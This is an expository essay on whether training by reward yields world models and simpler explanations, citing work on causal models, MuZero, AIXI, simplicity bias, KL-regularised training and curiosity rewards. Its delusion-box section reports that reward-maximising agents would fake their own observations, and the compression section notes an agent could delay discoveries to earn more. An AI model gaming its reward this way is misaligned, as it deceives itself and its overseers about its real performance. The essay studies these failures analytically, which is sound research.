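In these theorems the goals vary and the environment stays the same. Earlier, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied an agent with one goal whose environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The changes, called shifts, are outside interventions that fix a variable at some value or transform its value without regard to the other variables. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to make good decisions there without first experimenting on the patients.

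Suppose an agent makes the best decision under every such shift and every random mixture of shifts. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks, its decisions determine the whole causal network behind the outcome it is rewarded for, including variables it never observes. If its decisions are good but not optimal, they determine an approximation of the network, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret as long as the regret is small. The approximation may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under all these shifts.

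The mixtures have the same role as *k* in the coin example. Suppose operating is worth 3 units more than waiting under one shift and 1 unit less under another. If the environment applies one of the two shifts at random, the best decision changes from operating to waiting when the probability of the second shift rises above ¾. That threshold gives the ratio between the two differences in value, and enough such ratios determine the probabilities in the network.

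The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables on which the outcome depends, as when a doctor makes a prognosis. Richens and Everitt expect that this can be relaxed.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works, so no single decision is right everywhere.
- The agent copes with shifts in every relevant variable. This is a very demanding condition, and they expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to reveal only part of the network.

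They also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This assumption strengthens the result, because an agent that had to identify the shift itself would need at least as much knowledge.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose each state records the air pressure and a barometer's reading. An agent that knows how the two change together can plan for goals about either. If somebody tampers with the barometer, the agent also needs to know which one affects the other.

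Richens and Everitt think their result could explain how training on a narrow objective leads to general competence, as Silver and colleagues proposed. An agent rewarded in many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, which it can then use for other tasks. But they caution that a simple reward signal may not be enough. If the training data fit two causal diagrams equally well, the agent cannot determine from reward which is right.

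### Being right only about what affects reward

An agent with a single goal in a single environment needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that in an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, an optimal policy for any one non-constant reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment above, that is about 46 bits. Such an environment has 100 state-action pairs, each with its own set of probabilities, so the policy contains an average of less than half a bit about each pair.

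Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this economy into a principle for designing systems. A planning agent uses its model to work out how good an action is, by computing

r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Here *r* is the immediate reward, γ the discount, *p* the probability of each next state *s′*, and *v* the value of that state. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same results for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions *v*. For an agent that uses only those policies and value functions, a model that is value equivalent to the real environment is as good as a perfect one.

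Such a model can be quite wrong. Suppose the tide carries the pebble collector to one of three beaches, which have 0, 5 and 10 pebbles. It reaches the first beach half the time and the third beach half the time. A model that always predicts the second beach gives the correct expected number of pebbles, 5, although it never predicts the right beach. Now suppose the collector sometimes gathers shells, and only the second beach has any, 8 of them. The model predicts 8 shells, but the collector finds none. Only the true probabilities give the correct expected number of both pebbles and shells.

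Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as one adds policies and value functions, fewer models remain value equivalent to the environment, until in the limit only the true model is left. They also find that when a model is too small to represent everything, training it for value equivalence can lead to better decisions than training it to predict the next state. So when reward depends on only a few things, modeling the rest accurately can waste capacity.

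*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives another argument against predicting more than the reward. A system can choose between options by first predicting what each will do. But it computes these predictions from information it already has, so they add no evidence, and its choices can't be better than that information allows, however long it simulates. The paper's theorem compares decision rules that have the same information but doesn't hold network size fixed, so a world model might still make a good decision easier to learn or compute.

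The best-known system with a model of this kind is MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, but MuZero had to learn its own model. They trained the model to predict rewards, good moves and the eventual outcome, but not to reconstruct the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and also learned to play Atari video games.

Two studies have examined errors in MuZero's model. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) compared the internal states that the model predicts after a series of actions with those the system forms when it observes the real result. The two could diverge, which can make planning unstable. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those in its training, which limited how much the system could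 improve by planning further. This matters less in play, because MuZero's search favours moves that its policy already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those moves.

These results fit the theorems. MuZero is trained for one goal per game, mostly on positions that its own play leads to, so being accurate about anything else does little to increase its reward. A physicist trying to explain how the game works would care just as much about the other cases.

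### Does fitness beat truth?

There is a similar dispute about whether evolution favours animals that see the world as it is. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, argue that it does not. They compare two strategies for using sensory information to choose between options. The "truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of the world for each option, then picks the option whose estimated state offers the most fitness. The "fitness-only" strategy picks the option with the highest expected fitness. According to their theorem, fitness-only does better for most combinations of payoffs and prior probabilities, and this share increases with the number of possible perceptions.

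For example, suppose one patch of forest has a 60% chance of offering 5 units of food and a 40% chance of offering none, while another has a 60% chance of offering 4 units and a 40% chance of offering 10. The truth strategy compares the most likely amounts, 5 and 4, and chooses the first patch, which offers 3 units on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses the second patch, which offers 6.4 on average.

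The truth strategy loses in this example because it discards its uncertainty. An animal that kept accurate probabilities for all the possible states would choose the second patch too. So the theorem is a good argument against settling on a single best guess, but a weaker one against accuracy.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) replied on different grounds in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They note that the earlier models gave the animal a single measure of usefulness. A person may want a stick as firewood one day and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same on both days, so one way of seeing it has to serve both goals. In their evolutionary simulations, the fittest perceptual systems represented the world more accurately as the number of independent goals increased.

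Accuracy becomes necessary when the same information has to serve many different goals or many changed environments. The reply applies this condition to perception, and it is the same condition that applied to the pebble collector once shells were added. With one fixed reward, accuracy is necessary only where errors affect that reward. A designer who wants reward to produce accurate knowledge of some data should therefore vary the questions the system must answer about the data. How varied the rewards are in an actual training programme, and whether the system succeeds at them, has to be checked case by case.

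### An implicit model is not yet an explanation

Even an accurate world model may not be an explanation. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators, simulators and policies that contain a model only implicitly. None of the theorems requires the agent's model to be written out, as an explanation would be.

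An enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1. An observer could therefore compute all the transition probabilities from the table, even though they aren't written in it. Similarly, anyone can compute "90% heads" from the list of 1,000 tosses, even though that figure isn't written in the list. In both cases, the observer does part of the explaining by asking the questions and drawing the conclusions.

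The recovered model need not be short either. Cifuentes gives a small example in which an agent moves left or right among five positions, and each move sometimes fails. If every move succeeds with the same probability, one number describes them all, but the procedure returns a separate estimate for each move. The theorem holds whether or not anything in the agent reflects the common rule, so any preference for the shorter description would need another source.

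A system that encodes a model of the world may not be able to use it. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Showing that a system uses its model requires examining its internal activity. Richens and Everitt describe such an experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and when they altered that representation, the language model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for boards that could not have occurred in training. The language model learned from prediction rather than reward, but the same test applies to systems trained by reward.

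People expect an explanation to answer some questions that transition probabilities can't. Nayebi proves that even exact probabilities don't in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two pills each cure half of all patients. The cure rates are the same whether both pills cure the same people or each cures exactly those the other doesn't. An agent could choose perfectly between the pills for every goal in the theorem without its choices revealing which is true, but a doctor who understood the disease would know whether to try the second pill after the first had failed.

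Richens and Everitt see their theorem as a way to close the gap between competence and understanding. They mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which is accurate but, according to a study they cite, did not improve understanding of how proteins fold. They argue that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a system that is capable and robust enough. This would be valuable, but the explanation would come from the extraction procedure, and the reward would have produced only the competence.

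The procedure could also help check the explanations a system gives in words. Richens and colleagues show that the same questions recover an agent's beliefs, true or false, if the agent does well by the standards of those beliefs rather than in the real environment. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A system might state this correctly and yet switch buttons at *k* = 60, in which case its choices would be based on a different model from the one it stated.

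## Where a preference for simpler explanations could come from

The theorems on world models do not explain why a trained system would favour short hypotheses. The preference could come from a prior the designer specified, the way neural networks learn, a penalty on complexity, or the reward itself.

### A prior written in by hand

AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises reward and also obeys Occam's razor. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, first supposes that an agent knows the probability μ(q) of every possible environment *q*. An environment here is a program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. The best policy *p* is then the one that maximises

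Σ μ(q) V(p,q),

where V(p,q) is the total reward that *p* would earn in *q*. A real agent doesn't know μ, so Hutter replaces it with a universal distribution that Ray Solomonoff had devised for predicting sequences. In this distribution, a program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ. If two programs both reproduce everything the agent has observed and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much.

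AIXI's preference for simpler explanations comes from its initial weights rather than from reward. These weights are set before the agent receives any reward, and they would be the same whatever the rewards were for. They determine only what the agent expects. It chooses its outputs purely to maximize reward, even though its beliefs follow Occam's razor. If a scorer gave more reward for the list of coin tosses than for "90% heads", AIXI would use short programs to predict this and then output the list.

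No computer can run AIXI. Hutter describes a limited version that can match any agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps per decision. This version needs computation time of the order of *t*·2^*l*, so each extra bit of program length doubles the time. Developers of language models don't write in a prior like AIXI's, so any preference for short hypotheses in their systems must have arisen differently.

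### What a network learns most easily

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions even when more complex ones would fit the training data equally well. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and part of it is present before training starts. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews work on Boolean functions, which map a string of zeros and ones to a single 0 or 1. One can write such a function as a column of outputs, one for each possible input, and measure its complexity by how far a compression program shortens the column. With seven inputs the column has 128 entries, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and almost all of them have columns that look random. Yet networks with random parameters compute the simple functions far more often than they would if every function were equally likely.

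*SimBa* (2024), a study of network design for reinforcement learning, relies on the same effect. It scores a design's simplicity as 1 divided by the complexity of the function the network computes, averaged over random starting parameters. Comparing trained networks would be harder, because in reinforcement learning the data change as the policy changes. The score uses only untrained networks, so reward can't affect it.

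Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use minimum description length to predict which function a network will learn. For a hypothesis *p* and *N* training examples, they compare values of

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that one wastes by encoding the data with *p* instead of the true probabilities. This quantity is known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The cost of the hypothesis is fixed while the waste grows with the data, so the best hypothesis can change as *N* increases.

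Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of a digit partly gave away the answer. In other versions, a watermark did too, but only to a network that had memorised many watermark patterns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per image, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per image. After 3,600 images, the shape rule uses fewer bits in total. If a rule based on the watermarks takes 10,000 bits and wastes none, it uses the fewest in total after 180,000 images.

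More data therefore favour a more complex rule whenever that rule predicts better. This helps when the simple rule is a shortcut, such as relying on colour. But beyond some point, the extra data lead the network to rely on watermarks, and it fails when the watermarks change. Marty and colleagues varied the noise and the number of watermarks, and found that the sample sizes at which the networks switched rules had a correlation of 0.976 with those the theory predicted.

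They trained their networks on correct labels, so the result may not apply to training by reward. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the learner. They estimate L(p) from the extra loss a network accumulates while learning, so a hypothesis counts as simple if the network learns it quickly. They suggest that pretraining reduces this extra loss. A famous physical law might then be simpler for a language model than an equally short law that nobody has written about.

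When a system states its hypotheses in words, simplicity bias applies to the function from prompt to response, and a simple function can produce a long hypothesis. For example, copying 1,000 coin tosses from the prompt into the answer is simpler than counting them to answer "90% heads", so a bias towards simple functions could favour the list.

### Penalties on complexity

Designers can also charge a system for complexity. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to maximise

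E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] − β I(A;S).

The first term is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. I(A;S) is the mutual information between actions and states, which measures how much the agent's choice of action depends on the state it is in. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for this dependence. At each step the agent loses β(log π(a|s) − log p(a)), where π(a|s) is the probability of the action in that state and p(a) is how often the agent takes it overall. The penalty is therefore larger for actions the agent reserves for special situations than for habitual ones.

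Wu and Sims tested the method in two small grid worlds, where agents had to reach a goal without falling into holes or off a cliff. Heavier penalties led to simpler policies and lower rewards. The researchers then moved the agents through 20 versions of each world with different hazards. Agents under a heavy penalty lost less reward when the hazards changed, but agents under a light one did better in the end.

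A policy can be simple in this sense without having a short description. An agent might visit all 64 squares of a grid equally often and always move left or right. It could go right on the top half and left on the bottom half, or it could follow a random table that assigns right to 32 squares and left to the others. Both policies have a mutual information of exactly one bit, although the table takes far longer to write down. A system that answered "90% heads" about every coin would have a mutual information of zero, but it would usually be wrong.

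Other penalties apply to patterns of behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) penalises complexity in the sequence of actions, which favours regular and repetitive movement. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) looks for policies of low Kolmogorov complexity, which short programs can produce. This measure is closer to description length, but a policy that copies the record from the prompt would also count as simple.

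For language models, the easiest penalty to apply is a deduction for every token in the response, but a short response can express a complex hypothesis. "See the record above" takes about five tokens, but it explains nothing without the record, so the record's 1,000 bits count as part of the hypothesis. Brevity also doesn't ensure accuracy, since "Fair coin" is as brief as "90% heads" but fits the data much worse. The deduction can also apply to the reasoning that leads to a hypothesis, so a model might lose reward for a long derivation of a very short law. To reward simplicity itself, a scorer would have to measure total description length, as rewards for compression do.

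### Is there an Occam's razor for actions?

Occam's razor normally applies to beliefs. An instrumental version would give an agent a reason to prefer simple policies even without a penalty for complexity, but it is hard to see why such a reason should exist. Probabilities must add up to one, so making one hypothesis more likely makes others less likely, and only a few hypotheses can have short codes. Expected rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one action can turn out better than expected without the others being any worse. A huge table that gives an action for every possible observation also earns as much as a simple rule that picks the same actions.

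One argument for an instrumental razor is that designers and training procedures must estimate a policy's value from a limited number of trials. If they try enough complicated policies, some will do well by luck, just as a flexible curve can fit noise. The counting argument for short hypotheses therefore also applies to short policies.

The reply is that simplicity helps here only because the designer is predicting how much reward the policy will earn on new tasks. On this view, reinforcement learning benefits from a simple rule for predicting reward from actions, but not from a simple rule for choosing actions. Common practice fits this fairly well. Networks that predict values are commonly trained with penalties on large parameters, which favour simpler functions. Several leading methods for training policies instead add an entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to vary its actions.

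A policy can also be simple because it is based on a simple belief. If an agent holds a short hypothesis about its environment, "do whatever is best according to this hypothesis" is a short description of a policy, although working out what is best may take too much computation. This doesn't explain why the agent chose that hypothesis.

A preference for simpler explanations might come from reward for correct predictions. In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) imagine two commuters who check whether a bus runs in each half-day and record 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. One concludes that it runs in every even-numbered half-day. The other, who cares only about fit, picks the theory that the record follows the binary digits of 43/128. This theory fits equally well but predicts that the bus will run in the next half-day and never again.

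In Gilboa and Samuelson's model, an agent predicts an endless series of zeros and ones and earns the long-run share of correct predictions. A process like evolution selects how agents choose among theories. When the series follows a fixed rule and the agent can consider every candidate rule, an agent that picks the simplest theory that fits the data eventually predicts perfectly and earns 1. An agent that chooses evenhandedly among all the theories that fit earns only 0.5, because it keeps switching from the true theory to others that fit the data equally well.

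So a payoff can select a preference for simplicity without measuring it. But Gilboa and Samuelson point out that any other ranking works equally well, as long as only finitely many theories come before each one. An agent could rank a thousand extremely complicated theories first. It would drop each one after a wrong prediction, and a finite number of mistakes doesn't affect a long-run average. Even an agent that just keeps its current theory until the data refute it can earn 1, if it has some chance of picking the true theory each time it chooses again.

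In a limited run, however, early mistakes reduce the total reward. The agent makes at most one mistake for every theory it ranks ahead of the true one. If most of the training problems have simple answers, ranking simple theories first will earn more reward. Reward could therefore favour simplicity, but only because better predictions earn reward and the problems happen to have simple answers.

### Two answers with the same reward

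Suppose instead that a verifier accepts both the list and the rule. The following calculation uses invented numbers and isn't from the works cited. A policy gives the list with probability 0.3, the rule "90% heads" with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. The list and the rule each earn 1, and the wrong answer earns 0, so the expected reward *J* is 0.4.

The policy is a softmax, which means that each answer has an adjustable score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient, or the rate at which expected reward rises with an answer's score, is

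p (r − J),

where *p* is the probability of the answer and *r* its reward. This gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the list, 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rule and 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 for the wrong answer. The list gets three times the push of the rule because the policy gives it three times as often. Their scores move apart, and the ratio between their probabilities rises above 3 to 1.

If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the probabilities develop as follows:

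| Stage | List | Rule | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 70% accepted | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| 90% accepted | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% accepted | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 99.9% accepted | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The rule's probability rises a little at first, as probability moves from the wrong answer to both accepted ones. Then it falls, and in the limit the list has all the probability. If the policy had started with the rule at 0.3 and the list at 0.1, the same process would have moved all the probability to the rule.

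A penalty for departing from the base model changes the outcome. Developers usually subtract β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is best under this objective:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the base model. With β = 0.2, an accepted answer has its base probability multiplied by about 148 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The result is 74% for the list, 25% for the rule and 1% for the wrong answer, so the ratio stays at 3 to 1. This agrees with a theorem by Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, that each correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it had in the base model.

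Equal reward therefore preserves or amplifies an existing preference, but doesn't create one for the simpler answer. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a similar result for a common way of training language models on verifiable rewards. The objective doesn't depend on how a policy divides its probability among correct answers, yet on average training widens the lead of the answer that is already more likely. They confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct answers.

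Several methods are designed to keep one answer from taking nearly all the probability, but none of them measures simplicity. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for dividing probability unevenly among correct answers, which would bring the list and the rule to 50% each. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its probability, which has the same effect when rewards are equal. Gai and colleagues give correct answers a bonus for being rare in the base model. This would help the rule in the example, but no more than an equally rare hypothesis that is needlessly complicated. These methods do keep the rule available in case a later test rejects the list.

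### Staying close to the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning has a preference other than simplicity. Among the ways to solve a new task, it favours those closest to the original model in KL divergence. They trained a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and adding no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated tests hardly fell, while models that learned the same tasks by imitating supplied answers lost much more of their earlier ability.

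The difference came from training on the model's own outputs. A version that learned only from its own correct answers, without being trained away from its errors, did about as well as the full method. In a small experiment with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues also had a model imitate answers that were fully correct and as close as possible to the original policy. This preserved even more of the model's earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did.

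In that experiment, the network saw an image of a digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity. Perhaps the simplest policy is to say 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. This was one of the sets of answers the researchers trained the network to imitate, and it led to more forgetting than reward did, because the original network spread its answers over all the permitted digits. So a simple policy can still be far from the original network's.

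The same is true of the coin. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the rule is 3.3 bits from the base model, and one that always gives the list is 1.7 bits away. A mixture of 75% list and 25% rule is closest, at 1.3 bits. Under a theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues, training converges to this mixture, but in the exact calculation it ends with the list alone. The theorem assumes that each update fits the policy to its own accepted answers exactly, or closely enough that the errors over all updates have a finite sum. With small gradient steps, the errors shrink too slowly to meet this condition. In both cases, the list ends up more likely than the rule because the base model already favoured it.

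### What could tip the balance

The example treats the three answers as separate, but a language model uses the same parameters for many answers and tasks. Turner's argument implies that rewards for finding rules on other problems could make the model more likely to use the rule on this one. But copying is also a general skill, so a model that has earned reward by copying records elsewhere would be more likely to copy this one.

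Real training also samples a limited number of responses, so chance affects the outcome. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 0.1 appears at least once about 57% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.01 appears only about 8% of the time. An answer whose probability falls that low is seldom reinforced and may never recover. Lochab and colleagues found that even when all correct answers began with equal probability, random differences between samples eventually made one dominant. Chance can therefore produce a strong preference for one answer regardless of how simple it is.

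The most important omission is that a rule can earn more reward than a list when the verifier checks new cases. Suppose the verifier tests new tosses in some fraction of attempts, and the rule always passes these tests while the list always fails. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.2, the rule becomes the more probable answer once that fraction exceeds about 22%, which is β times the natural logarithm of 3. Below that, the best policy still gives the list more often. Without the penalty, the best policy is always to give the rule, however rarely the verifier tests new tosses, but a policy that initially favours the list may stop sampling the rule before training reaches the best policy.

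## Rewards that pay for the explanation itself

A verifier that tests a rule on new tosses rewards it only for predicting them. Some researchers have designed rewards that measure the explanation more directly, by how many bits it saves, how much uncertainty it removes or how much it helps another system.

### Bits saved by a better compressor

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) treats explaining data as compressing them. Newton's law of gravity, for example, can be written as a short piece of code that greatly shortens a record of falling apples. General relativity shortens the record further by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber proposes rewarding an agent for each such improvement in compression.

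His agent stores everything it observes. A compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to encode this history, while a controller chooses actions and learns by reinforcement. When the compressor changes from *p* to *p′*, the controller receives

r = C(p,h) − C(p′,h),

where *h* is the history so far and C the number of bits that a compressor needs for it. In the simplest version, C is the length of a program that reproduces the whole history. Another version adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so that halving the time is worth as much as saving one bit.

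Suppose the compressor first treats the 1,000 coin tosses as fair and needs 1,000 bits. When it switches to "90% heads", it needs about 474, and the controller earns the difference, 526. After that, the controller earns nothing more from this coin, however well the rule keeps working. The formula compares both compressors on the same history because a longer history usually takes more bits. With the same rule, 2,000 tosses take about 943 bits, so comparing that with the earlier 474 would punish the agent for collecting data.

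If the reward depended on the level of compression, the agent could earn it by sitting in the dark. Its observations would never change, so they would compress almost perfectly. Under Schmidhuber's formula, the agent soon earns nothing in the dark, because the compressor has no room to improve. It also earns nothing by watching a screen of random noise, because no compressor can shorten the record. The agent earns the most from data that it can't compress yet but can learn to compress.

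Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, rewarded the agent for errors in its predictions, assuming that the predictor would improve wherever it made large errors. But the predictor's errors on noise stay large however long it trains, so this reward leads the agent to seek noise. In 1991 he began to reward the predictor's improvement instead. In a 1997 version, two programs proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results, so a program could profit only from regularities that its opponent had not learned.

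But unless C counts everything the compressor stores, noise can earn a reward. Schmidhuber also suggests using a neural network that stays the same size while its predictions improve. If C then counts only the bits needed to correct the network's predictions, a large network could memorise 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and earn a reward of up to 1,000 bits, even though it would only have moved the list of tosses into its parameters.

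Another weakness is that a later discovery can earn a larger reward. The controller earns 526 bits if the compressor finds the rule "90% heads" after 1,000 tosses, but about 1,057 if it finds the rule after 2,000, because the rule then shortens a longer record. An agent that could influence its compressor would therefore do better to postpone the discovery, unless later rewards count for less.

### Rewards for information

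Laurent Orseau, partly in work with Lattimore and Hutter, developed agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, distinguish two kinds. Both start with a set of hypotheses about the environment, give each a weight, and update the weights as observations come in. The entropy-seeking agent looks for observations that its hypotheses, taken together, make hard to predict. The information-seeking agent looks for observations that will change the weights. Its gain from an observation *e* is

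Ent(w) − Ent(w|e),

where Ent(w) is the entropy of the weights, a measure in bits of how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose an agent can toss one of two coins. It knows that the first is fair, and it considers the second equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time. A toss of the first coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The agent expects the second coin to land heads with probability 0.7, so a toss of that coin has an entropy of about 0.88 bits. An entropy-seeking agent therefore tosses the first coin, even though it already knows that coin is fair. An information-seeking agent tosses the second, because the expected information gain is about 0.15 bits for the second coin and zero for the first.

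Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested such agents in a simulated 10-by-10 maze. When he put a source of random signals next to the starting position, the entropy-seeking agents watched it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. In a maze without this source, but with a dispenser that gave rewards at random intervals, the information-seeking agent visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable squares in 200 steps. Two entropy-seeking agents visited 86.9% and 72.7%.

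The information-seeking agent did worse when its hypotheses differed only about where the dispenser was, visiting 77.2% of the squares on average. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn under any of its hypotheses, so it wandered at random. The reward therefore encourages the agent to learn only facts about which it already has competing hypotheses. This is close to Deutsch's complaint that Bayesian updating can only choose among guesses somebody has already made.

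Information gain does not reward simplicity either. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis, much like Goodman's "grue", that green emeralds will turn blue after next Tuesday. Until then, no observation can distinguish this from the hypothesis that emeralds are simply green, so neither can give the agent more information than the other. In the most general version of these agents, the preference for the simpler hypothesis comes from the initial weights assigned to the hypotheses, as in AIXI.

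### An agent that can edit its own observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which agents would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that the box applies to the incoming observation. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can make it show anything.

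An agent that maximises reward will make the box show the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let *P* be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than *P* per step, and not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent has to be about 67% sure. Aslanides simulated a similar case, in which an agent searched a maze for the reward dispenser. One square in the maze would make all the agent's observations maximally rewarding. When that square came within the agent's planning range of six steps, the agent stopped searching and went straight there.

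A prediction-seeking agent, which is rewarded each time it correctly predicts its next observation, also uses the box. It sets the box to show an easily predicted sequence and no longer observes the world. An agent that is rewarded for accuracy and can choose its own data therefore gets the most reward by choosing data that need no explanation.

The knowledge-seeking agent in the paper tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, each weighted by its initial probability. A signal that the agent wrote itself gives it no information about what lies behind the box, so all the environments that contain a box would remain possible however long it watched such signals. The agent has to let real observations through to rule out more of them. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that it will not use the box consistently.

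They present most of their claims as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. Their claim about knowledge-seeking strictly applies only to an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, and they only expect that an agent still learning its environment would behave the same way. Their agent is also entropy-seeking, and their environments contain no randomness. In a noisy world, such an agent could get stuck watching static on a television, which would have much the same effect as a delusion box.

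All of these agents compute which action will bring the most of some quantity and then take it. Turner argues that training by reward need not produce such an agent. So the result for the reward-maximising agent shows what a system would do if training made it track reward, but not that a trained language model would use a delusion box.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* suggests a different defence, in which the agent calculates how well things are going from its model of the environment instead of from its raw observations. As long as the model is accurate, the agent gains nothing by faking its observations. An agent with an inaccurate model has more basic problems, such as failing to recognise dangerous objects. But the defence is awkward when the goal is an accurate model, because the agent would be using the model to judge the model's own accuracy.

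### Searching for equations

A simpler defence is to fix the data in advance. In symbolic regression, a program receives a table of measurements and has to find an equation that fits it. *Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen, 2019) describes a neural network that proposes equations and is trained by reward for better fit. The paper summarises the method as "use a large model to search the space of small models".

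A simple reward for fit is 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the average error, scaled to the spread of the data. It gives 1 for a perfect fit and approaches 0 as the fit gets worse. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search for an equation needs only one good proposal. Suppose one network always proposes equations that score 0.8, while another scores 0.2 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1.0 in the other. The first has the higher average, but only the second finds the equation. Petersen therefore uses a risk-seeking policy gradient, which trains for the best results rather than the average.

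This partly answers the worry that training by reward eliminates ideas before they have time to develop. Under a risk-seeking method, a network can keep making mostly bad proposals without penalty, as long as some are very good. But the good proposals still have to appear in the sample, and the method still uses the score to identify them.

Petersen tested the method on standard problems with known equations and counted how often it recovered the exact equation. It did so more often than several other methods, including Eureqa, an established program for the task, with both clean and noisy data.

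Exact recovery is a stricter test than the reward. Suppose the true equation is *y* = sin *x* and the measurements cover *x* from −0.5 to 0.5. The equation *y* = *x* − *x*³/6 is never off by more than about 0.0003 in this range, so it earns almost the full reward. But at *x* = 3 it gives −1.5, while sin *x* is about 0.14. If the measurements contain errors larger than 0.0003, the sine may not even earn a higher reward. A designer could distinguish the two equations by measuring over a wider range.

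A reward based only on fit would also give the maximum score to a polynomial that passes through every point. The method limits complexity by having the network choose among short mathematical expressions, and it lets researchers impose further constraints while the network generates an equation. The preference for small equations therefore comes largely from the designers. If they allowed equations of any length, they would have to reduce the reward for each symbol or rely on the network's own tendency to produce short equations.

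### Rules that another model has to use

Most tasks have no table to fit and no known equation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reward a language model for writing a rule that helps a second model solve new problems. In one of their tasks, each problem lists a walker's steps north, south, east and west, and the answer is whether the walker ends up at the starting point. The first model receives three solved problems and writes a general rule, a procedure of three to six steps, and a note on where the rule applies. The second model, the solver, receives this text and an unseen problem, and its parameters stay fixed throughout.

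The first model never sees the new problem, so it can't hide the answer in the rule. Because the solver doesn't learn, the two models can't develop a private code. The first model initially learns the format from examples written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash and selected because they worked in practice. Reinforcement learning then compares eight candidate rules at a time.

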